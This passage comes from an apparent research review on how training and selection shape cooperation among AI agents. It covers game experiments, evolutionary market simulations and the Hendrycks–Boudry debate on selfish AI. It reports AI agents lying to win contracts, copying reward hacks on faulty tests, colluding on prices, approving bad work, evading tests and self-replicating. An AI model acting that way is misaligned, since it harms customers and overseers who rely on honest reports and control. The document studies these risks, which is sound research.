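Post-trained models also cooperated less overall when they could see forty rounds. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with 14% after imitation training and 10% after the final training stage. The base models' rate hardly changed when the benefits did, so some of their apparent generosity may have been close to random choice. Their cooperation rates in other games were far from 50%, so random choice can't fully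 explain their behavior.

One test suggests that the post-trained models were not simply calculating what would benefit them. Liu and colleagues told them that the current round was the last, so retaliation could no longer influence anyone. Showing them the record of past play still lowered contributions to a shared pool by 16 points after imitation training and 12 after the final training stage, though the effect varied widely between models.

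None of these training stages was designed around games with other agents, so the results aren't direct evidence of what multi-agent training selects for. But they show that a model can start multi-agent training already inclined to withdraw cooperation when it sees a long record.

### Why the results differ

The main training designs produce agents that treat the same partners quite differently:

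| Training | With its own kind | With an unconditional cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward, against copies | Defects | Exploits | Defects |
| Summed reward, against copies | Cooperates | Cooperates | Gives way |
| Advantage Alignment | Usually cooperates | Cooperates in some games, exploits in others | Mostly defends itself |
| Own reward, mixed pool | Usually cooperates | Exploits | Defends itself |

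An agent trained on summed reward is always rewarded for its partner's gains. Under Advantage Alignment, a partner's gain can count for or against the agent depending on how the game has gone, so only Advantage Alignment teaches the agent to defend itself.

Training in a mixed pool changes how an agent's partners behave, but still rewards the agent only for its own results. When a partner adapts during the game, cooperating can increase the agent's reward within a single episode, so an ordinary policy gradient can reinforce the moves that led the partner to cooperate.

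It is less clear why variety worked for Weis and colleagues but not for Piche and colleagues, whose agents still became greedy when trained on their own reward against a store of their earlier versions. Earlier versions of one model probably resemble each other far more than random strategies do, and few of them would have rewarded an agent for adapting. The language models also had only ten rounds to learn about a partner and use what they learned, while the small networks had a hundred.

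The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. A further experiment could separate the effects of variety and time by training a language model against random simple strategies in half its games, first for ten rounds and then for a hundred. Adding unconditional cooperators to the final test would show whether the model had learned to reciprocate or only to cooperate with partners that can retaliate.

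## Experiments that select among language-model agents

Developers can change a population of language-model agents without training any of them, by dropping the agents that score badly and copying those that score well. They may copy a model, a written strategy or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work). The models' weights stay fixed, so this selection can only spread behaviour that the models can already produce. If a model writes the new variants, its earlier training may also lead it to change them in one direction.

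### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve copies of one model each wrote a strategy for a donor game. In each round, a donor chose how much of its resources to give up, and a randomly chosen recipient got twice that amount. Agents never met the same partner again, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote modified versions, and joined them for the next generation.

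Vallinder and Hughes ran each of three models five times, for ten generations per run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation rose sharply in three runs. Agents in those runs gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. With GPT-4o, cooperation declined in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

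Selection may not have caused these trends. Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous, so the populations would have drifted in the same directions even if survivors had been chosen at random. There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, but this was true in only two generations of GPT-4o's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes.

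In another version of the experiment, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in only 0.06% and ended up richer than without the option, perhaps because the threat alone encouraged donations, or perhaps by chance, since there were only five runs.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents linked in networks played a repeated prisoner's dilemma while their prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted whether the prompts were in English, French or Hindi, so GPT-4o's decline in the donor game was not a fixed property of the model. The stability of cooperation depended on which agents were linked to each other.

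### Separating selection from biased rewriting

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the comparison that the donor game lacked. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. The market worked like this:

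1. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.
2. Under one payment rule, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length was free. Under the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.
3. An agent whose balance fell below zero dropped out.
4. The program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote its prompt "with variation". A new agent started with that prompt and 1,000 units.

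Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the payment rule, so neither could plan for it. The agents also got no feedback, had no memory and never interacted.

The neutral condition had no payments. Two random agents dropped out each round, and rewritten copies of random agents replaced them. Any steady change in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

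| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but if real, it would account for about half of the rise in accuracy under the fine. Accuracy under the fine still ended significantly above the neutral level, so selection caused part of the rise under the fine. The extra tokens under the fine could have come from rewriting alone.

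The evidence for selection is clearer under the token charge, where answers became shorter and less accurate despite the apparent drift towards longer and more accurate ones. Selection was also more severe. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. An agent had to average 100 tokens or fewer to break even. The average agent was still losing about 60 units a round at the end, so answers would probably have become shorter still in a longer experiment.

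The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. Prompts from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those from the other market contain instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations.

### Traits that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed under the token charge, even though the charge did not penalize accuracy. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection did not create the link.

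Biologists call characteristics that change together in this way correlated traits. In the standard model, which Lande and Arnold set out in 1983, selection on one trait also moves a second trait that has no effect of its own on success:

change in the second trait = inherited covariance of the two traits × strength of selection on the first

A developer who selects agents only for low running costs or high sales could therefore change how the agents treat others, if the model links the two. Pilgrim and colleagues showed such a link only for accuracy, which is at most a matter of diligence towards a customer. No published experiment appears to have measured one for fairness or spite. A developer could test for it before selecting any agents, by rewriting prompts at random and measuring both traits in the resulting agents.

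The experiment used one model and one task, and its customers paid for wrong answers. Customers who checked answers would also reward accuracy, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market with such customers.

### Reciprocity in populations of twelve

Agents that do arithmetic without interacting can't reciprocate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated selection among those strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models.

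Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into code. The 12 agents in a population all played each other, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each agent inherited only an attitude and drew a random strategy with that attitude for every match. Selection followed a Moran process, in which one agent at a time reproduces and its copy replaces a random agent. Agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce. This continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

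The table shows how many of 500 runs ended with only aggressive agents when Zúñiga Bolívar used the most direct prompt. An aggressive majority means eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
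| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If payoffs made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

The cooperative strategies won because they were mostly reciprocal. Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated about 99% of the time with each other but only 30% of the time with aggressive strategies. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperative agent facing an aggressive majority averages about 2.19 per round, while an aggressive agent averages 1.32. Errors reduce this advantage, probably by triggering retaliation.

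Selection clearly mattered, since aggressive agents took over far less often than chance would predict. But it could act only on attitudes that the models had already turned into strategies. When Zúñiga Bolívar had Claude criticise and refine its strategies first, aggressive agents took over 23% of the time instead of 2% when the attitudes started in equal numbers, and 59% instead of 12% when aggressive agents started in the majority. The outcome therefore depends partly on how good the models are at writing aggressive strategies.

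Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperative populations were the most common outcome in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. This is weaker evidence than the rarity of aggressive takeovers. With the direct prompt, neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones, so which of the two won was nearly random.

These populations did much better than the language models that became greedy when trained with reinforcement learning on their own reward in the same kind of game. The populations included reciprocal strategies from the start, and selection scored each attitude on whole matches instead of crediting single moves.

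### Large groups and large populations

Reciprocity is harder in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. A user's type combined one of three models with a "collective" or "selfish" attitude. The models had already written 512 strategies for each attitude and game, and each assistant played one of them.

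Users met in random groups of 4 or 64 and played 20 rounds of one of three games. In the public-goods game, all contributions were doubled and shared equally among the group. In the collective-risk game, members benefited only if at least half of them contributed. In the third game, they harvested a resource that regrew unless they took too much.

After four games, each user compared payoffs with a random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

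1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − peer's payoff))

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and the most successful possible peer at most 73% of the time. A small mutation rate kept every type available. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this, averaged over 100 runs:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
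|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

(Welfare is 0% at the worst possible group total and 100% at the best.)

In groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini users made up 65% of the population in the public-goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 users were the largest type in the resource game, at 38%.

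Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective users. Chance alone can't explain the effect in the public-goods game, because a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. In a single round, free riders would therefore earn more on average at either size. Group size probably also matters because many of the strategies respond to how many others cooperated in the last round, and a single player can change what the rest do next much more easily in a group of four than in a group of 64.

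The labels are also a poor guide to behaviour. When Willis and colleagues made copying more sensitive to payoffs in the four-player resource game, selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite users grew to 87% of the population. Welfare rose to 94%, because Gemini's "selfish" strategies preserved the resource in small groups.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, kept each group at six players and varied the number of agents competing for survival. Each player started with 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. Whoever paid least in a group kept the most, whether or not the group succeeded.

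Huynh and colleagues measured what five models earned in every pairing and used those payoffs to calculate which would spread by imitation. In a population of six, where each agent competes with the agents it plays, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the populations that selection favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven or eight.

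Larger playing groups therefore favoured selfishness, while a larger pool of competitors favoured the fair-share model. The effect of pool size fits the earlier calculation that the incentive to outdo one's partners weakens as the pool grows. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under selection between groups.

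Selection determined which model's habit became common, but the habit of contributing a fair share came from earlier training. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. When told in the prompt that only its own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed an average of 0.3 units at zero risk, down from 18, and Gemini contributed 1.4, down from 19.9.

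### Rules that make cooperation pay

A designer can also change the game instead of the population. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public-goods game, and told them to maximise their own points. The models played once without any mechanism and then under several. Repetition let them meet the same partner again. Mediation let them hand their move to a third party whose plan everybody could read. Contracts let them agree on payments that depended on what each player did.

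Tewolde and colleagues played each of six models against every other, then ran the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of each model. On the scale below, 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff before selection | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
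| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, and selection eliminated it, removing what little cooperation there was. The same selection process made cooperation nearly complete when there was a mechanism. In the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-highest earner and ended as the second-lowest, presumably because it had done well against models that then became rare.

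These results provide little evidence about kindness. The reasons the models gave for cooperating were mostly about their own benefit, and the same models defected when there was no mechanism. Selection favoured self-interested agents that could recognise when cooperation was to their advantage. The measured payoffs are also imprecise, because each combination of players met only three times.

Reputation worked less well, with an average payoff of 0.32 when models saw a partner's own record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's partners. In the donor game, by contrast, cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew less when Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain of records. Tewolde and colleagues give no selection result for reputation because payoffs under it don't come from fixed pairings.

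### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt without anyone replacing it. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its abilities, and a client chooses between them based only on what they say. After a session, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. An auditor with access to the truth counts the false claims.

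When Qwen3-Max was allowed to deceive, it won 12% of contracts before rewriting its instructions and 56% afterwards, and it also made more false claims. Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies carried over to new bidding tasks better than honest ones did.

The experiment doesn't test whether deception is "an evolutionarily stable strategy", as Ying and colleagues call it. No agent dropped out or was copied, so the results can't show whether a rare honest bidder would fail among deceivers. Each agent learned individually, from a single session. The agents also deceived from the start. When asked for a single proposal, with no mention of deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Rewriting mainly made their existing deception more effective, at least against GPT-4o, which played the client.

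If a market did copy the bidders that won most contracts, selection would probably spread these instructions.

### Cheating that spreads by exposure

Behaviour can also spread simply because agents see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

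Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating submission, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one permanent cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

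This is contagion rather than selection by score, because agents change their behaviour after seeing an example, and the behaviour can spread even without reward. Both processes can produce the same rise in a behaviour, so telling them apart requires checking whether it still spreads when it is no longer rewarded. Vaid had an AI reviewer assess submissions, and it rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record cheated too. If the behaviour had spread through selection on acceptance, the rejected cheats would have led to almost no further cheating.

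Agents were still more likely to copy a cheat that had succeeded. They copied it 96% of the time when the record said the system had accepted it, but 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. This resembles the payoff-based copying among Willis and colleagues' users, which counts as selection even though no users die. Agents may also treat an approved example as permission. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among team agents who had an empty record and had not read that statement, 4 of 68 cheated.

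Earlier training affects how easily a model picks up the habit. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, so the reason is unclear.

The cheating mostly stayed within the context where agents had seen it. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

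## Observation and argument: selection in AI development and markets

In the experiments so far, the experimenters decided how agents met, what they scored and which ones were copied. For AI as a whole, developers, customers and investors each make some of those decisions, but no one makes them all. Researchers disagree about what kind of agent the combined result will favour. They argue mostly from theory and analogy, because there has been little systematic observation of selection among AI agents in use.

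### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies and armies adapt models to different uses. Developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, so new models resemble old ones even when trained from scratch, and competitors imitate whatever succeeds.

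The next premise is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, one business agent might have instructions never to break the law, and another might have instructions not to get caught breaking it. They would act alike most of the time, but the second could take profitable opportunities that the first would have to refuse. An agent may also spread because it looks more useful than it is, or because a company depends on it too heavily to switch it off. Some developers may build more scrupulous agents, but Hendrycks expects rivals' agents to outcompete those agents.

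Hendrycks then asks whether the mechanisms that made animals cooperate would protect people:

- Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer. AIs far more capable than any human would gain little from returning our favours.
- Kin selection favours helping those who share one's heritable information, and AIs share much more of it with each other than with us. (The paper states the mathematical condition the wrong way round, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it.)
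- Group selection favours groups that work well together. If humans add nothing to a group of AIs, groups without humans will win.

The same mechanisms could work well between AIs, producing agents that cooperate with each other and neglect people, so Hendrycks does not predict agents that are selfish towards everyone. Such agents would be much like the parochial type in Wang and Wu's model of partner choice. Hendrycks considers better training objectives, artificial consciences and institutions promising ways to resist this outcome, though none is reliable alone.

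### Bred or wild?

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection only in a minimal sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

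Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so AI counts as domesticated. Developers also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems in large leaps, which makes the process less like the gradual adaptation of separate lineages. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines while fully controlling which ones it copies.

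Competition between companies does not necessarily make products more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and because regulators and courts punish failures. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft.

The comparison with airlines has another weakness. Passengers would be among the victims of a crash, so they have a reason to pay for safety. But when someone buys an agent that negotiates ruthlessly, the buyer gains and the other party loses. Customer choice would then favor agents that are loyal to their users but exploit other people.

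*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the most reassuring version of the domestication argument: people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic instead of dominant. The danger, on this view, is that AI will confirm its users' unrealistic beliefs. This may be right about how an agent treats its user, but an agent that always pleases its user could still mistreat other people and agents if the user wants it to.

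Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "selfish". For AI that is aware of its situation, Boudry and Friederich call a system selfish only if it values its own survival regardless of what its designers want. In the games described earlier, a selfish agent is one that maximises its own score. Selfishness in this second sense can emerge without wild evolution. When Wang and colleagues evolved rewards in small agents, the program controlled every act of copying, yet randomly matched agents still tended to become selfish. A developer who copies whichever agent earns most in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is also practising domestication, but will breed defectors. Domestication therefore lets people choose the selection criterion, but doesn't ensure that they choose one that favours cooperation.

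### Can breeders keep control?

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They differ from Boudry and Friederich mainly in how long they expect humans to keep control.

Farmers select cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and these traits don't help the cow or the maize escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it deceive people and evade control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control would select for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

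Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that chess programs have long outplayed every human without becoming harder to control. This is a good argument against the idea that ability automatically brings a wish to dominate, but a weaker one about agents that write code or handle money. A chess program's skill is useless outside chess, while the skills of these agents could also help them avoid supervision.

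In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) also object that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. A model that fails badly in one conversation in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 10,000 conversations without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in ten million conversations with users. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), concedes the risk but notes that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But those breeders were not trying to exclude failures this rare and harmful.

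Repeated testing could also change a population of models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models beliefs that have two separate values, one for how well they do on an alignment test and one for their true effect. Repeated selection on the test can spread deceptive beliefs throughout the population. This requires the beliefs to have an advantage beyond escaping notice, which has little effect by itself. If 5 models in 100 misbehave where testers look and another 5 misbehave only where testers don't look, removing the first group raises the second group's share only from 5% to 5.3%. But if the hidden misbehaviour also gives a model 10% more copies in each generation, the second group's share grows from 5% to half in 31 generations.

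### Whether deception is already evolving

Boudry attributes the deception seen in current models to their training on human writing, not to Darwinian selection. Models trained this way will produce deceptive text when the context suggests it, just as they will produce declarations of love. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. Boudry argues that selection has so far worked against deception, because laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively.

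In *Evolving Deception*, agents learned to win contracts by lying, but this case doesn't meet the standard because nobody copied the winners. Retraining, by contrast, removes only the deception that somebody notices.

Boudry also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems struggling to survive. But selection on parameters can be enough to produce a disposition. When El and Zou trained models for audience approval, disinformation increased because it won approval, although no model was struggling to survive. Commercial success can also affect later versions, because if a model sells more by misleading customers, its developer may keep whatever made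 it sell.

Selection can change behaviour that models already produce in far fewer generations than it may need to create a new drive. In the simulated market, a charge for tokens destroyed accuracy within 25 rounds. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, which may be true of a drive that no model yet has.

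### Many breeders and runaway copies

When developers release a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, platforms and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred in many directions without any central plan. Diverse breeders should make it less likely that all AI converges on one dangerous type. This answer works only if their criteria differ, and a thousand companies that all select for profit may push their agents in much the same direction.

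Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced without human control, or "went feral", as Boudry and Friederich call it. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into host computers to do it. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think they make uncontrolled evolution possible. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to vary and keep copying themselves.

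Even then, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues want absolute central control over AI reproduction. Boudry also supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less about policy than about the size of the threat.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 paper *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The rabies virus, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives as an example, shows that harm can occur without anything like human motives, because the virus manipulates the animals it infects despite having no intelligence.

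### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Most of the disputed premises are open to measurement:

| Disputed premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less scrupulous agents spread faster | Among agents of similar price and ability, customers keep those that break more rules | Customers, courts or insurers drive those agents out |
| Selecting for ability weakens control | After the same safety training, abler models evade supervision more often | Evasion stays level or falls as ability rises |
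| Breeders can't see what they are selecting | Serious faults in use are ones that tests missed | Tests predict faults in use, including rare ones |
| AI is going feral | Unauthorised copies persist, vary and leave further copies | Copies soon disappear, or never vary |
| AIs will favour each other over people | Agents offer other AIs better terms than they offer humans in the same position | Agents treat both alike |

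Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, similarly ask regulators for a reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model. One candidate measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further copies that an unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. The copies multiply if this number is above one, and selection begins if they also pass on differences that affect it.

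### Pressures that need no wild evolution

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks traces undesirable dispositions to competition, human data and repeated deployment, all of which can operate while humans remain fully in charge.

Competition during training can shape a model's dispositions, as when models trained to bargain for profit became less honest. People take revenge and favour their own group, and models can learn these dispositions from human writing before they interact with any other agent. Over repeated deployments, users and companies add further selection by keeping some systems and dropping others. These pressures can reinforce one another. For example, a model might learn to threaten from human examples, be rewarded in training when its threats work, and then be chosen by customers who want a tough negotiator.

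Competition between agents is only one of the pressures that shape an agent's dispositions. If a negotiating agent turns out to be vindictive, its developer would need to know which pressure was responsible before choosing a remedy. Changing the opponents in training, for example, would do little to correct a habit that came from human data.

### How developers train agents to work together

The experiments with small networks and language models suggest three questions to ask about any developer's training. Does each agent receive its own reward, or do they share one? Are an agent's partners copies of itself or different models? Do the agents' interests conflict in any of the tasks?

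There is little public evidence on these questions for the leading models. System cards, the documents developers publish about new models, mainly cover the finished model's capabilities and risks. How developers run their systems is easier to observe. According to Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, a single system may start dozens of models on demand, each for a brief task. But this doesn't show how the models were trained. A developer could reward all the members of such a team together, train only the model that directs the others, or train each member alone.

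These choices could lead to very different agents. In the game Coins, agents trained to maximize their combined reward cooperated well with each other but gave way to a selfish stranger. A model trained only in cooperative teams might have the same weakness, because it would never have met an opponent. If training also included negotiating or trading for its own profit, the model might learn to exploit strangers.

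Several kinds of training produce agents that cooperate with their own copies, so watching a model work with its copies won't reveal which kind of training it had. The resulting agents differ in how they treat unconditional cooperators and defectors, so a developer could tell outsiders more by reporting tests of its model with both kinds of partner.

### Who meets whom when a few models dominate

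If a few models run most agents, copies of the same model will meet constantly, but this alone doesn't favour Kantian dispositions. Suppose one model runs 40% of all agents and they meet at random. Every agent then has a 40% chance of meeting one that runs this model, whether or not it runs the model itself. The index of assortativity is the difference between the two groups' probabilities, so it is zero whatever the model's share.

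Assortment requires a model to interact with copies of itself more often than other models interact with it. This happens when a company uses one model for every agent on its team. If companies keep or replace whole models according to how well each agent does for itself, agents that can tell teammates from outsiders could become highly moral towards teammates and stay selfish towards everyone else, like the classmates in Alger and Weibull's example.

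The way a developer tests new versions also affects whether cooperation is selected for, as the choice of opponent does in evolution strategies. Suppose all the agents in a market run on one developer's model and cooperate half the time in the prisoner's dilemma used throughout. The developer tries a version that cooperates 60% of the time. If only 1% of customers get the new version, it earns less than the old one, so the developer drops it. If the developer switches everyone at once and compares results before and after, average earnings rise, so the developer keeps the new version.

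A larger trial wouldn't help. When customers are split evenly, both versions benefit from the new version's cooperation, and the old one still does better, at about 4.43 against 4.27. Side-by-side trials are sensible for comparing most product features, but in a social dilemma they favour the version that takes advantage of the other.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

A population of copies that cooperate perfectly may still be bad for everyone else. For example, two AI sellers might play the same prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means undercutting the other. If customers gain 10 in total from low prices and 4 from high ones, the sellers' cooperation raises their joint profit from 6 to 10 but lowers the total for sellers and customers from 16 to 14.

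A homo moralis that considers only what would happen if both sellers acted alike will choose the high price. It would choose the low price only if the payoff included the customers. Most experiments that count mutual cooperation as success include no one in the customers' position.

The pricing algorithms in the German petrol market appear to have learned to collude. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Yingtao Tian, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote strategic guidance for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices. The mechanisms differ, but neither depends on agents caring about each other. A seller that wants only profit has enough reason to collude if it expects its rival to do the same.

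Copies of one model may coordinate more easily than different models do. They are likely to interpret a situation in the same way, so each can predict what the other will do without sending a message that a regulator could find. If rival companies buy the same model, their prices may become coordinated without anyone at either company asking for it. Changing one company's model would be a simple test of whether the shared model is responsible.

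The outsider can also be the user. A company might have one copy of a model write code and another check it. If the copies share a reward for finishing quickly, the checker does best by approving bad work, and the company is left with the mistakes. Rewarding the checker for each real fault it finds would remove that incentive, but it would also set the two copies' interests against each other. A developer who wants honest checking may therefore have to train agents that cooperate with their copies on some tasks and refuse to on others.

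## Tests of whether trained behaviour becomes a lasting disposition

An agent that cooperated throughout training may be a Kantian, an altruist, a reciprocator, a selfish agent that always expected another round, or a network that has merely learned to choose the option marked "cooperate". All of them can earn the same score. Under Alger and Weibull's theorem, even inherited strategies and inherited preferences lead to the same behaviour. More data from the training game therefore won't distinguish these possibilities, and the evidence has to come from situations that training left out.

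### Situations that separate the types

The table shows what four types would do in a single round. The altruist gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own, and the Kantian has κ = 1.

| Situation | Selfish | Reciprocator | Altruist | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner known to defect | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Stranger it will never meet again | Defects | Depends on what it expects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
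| Exact copy of itself | Defects, unless it expects the copy to match its move | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Known cooperator, and nobody will find out | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Joint plan that harms outsiders, such as price-fixing | Joins if it profits | Joins if its partner does | Refuses if it also cares about outsiders | Joins, unless its rule covers outsiders |
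| Stag hunt with a partner sure to hunt hare | Hare | Hare | Hare | Stag |

Pairing an agent with a known defector shows whether it is a reciprocator or an unconditional cooperator, and the stag hunt distinguishes altruists from Kantians. A habit of choosing "cooperate" looks like altruism in the first four rows. An experimenter can detect the habit by renaming the moves, or by changing the payoffs so that cooperating helps nobody.

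### Moral rewards

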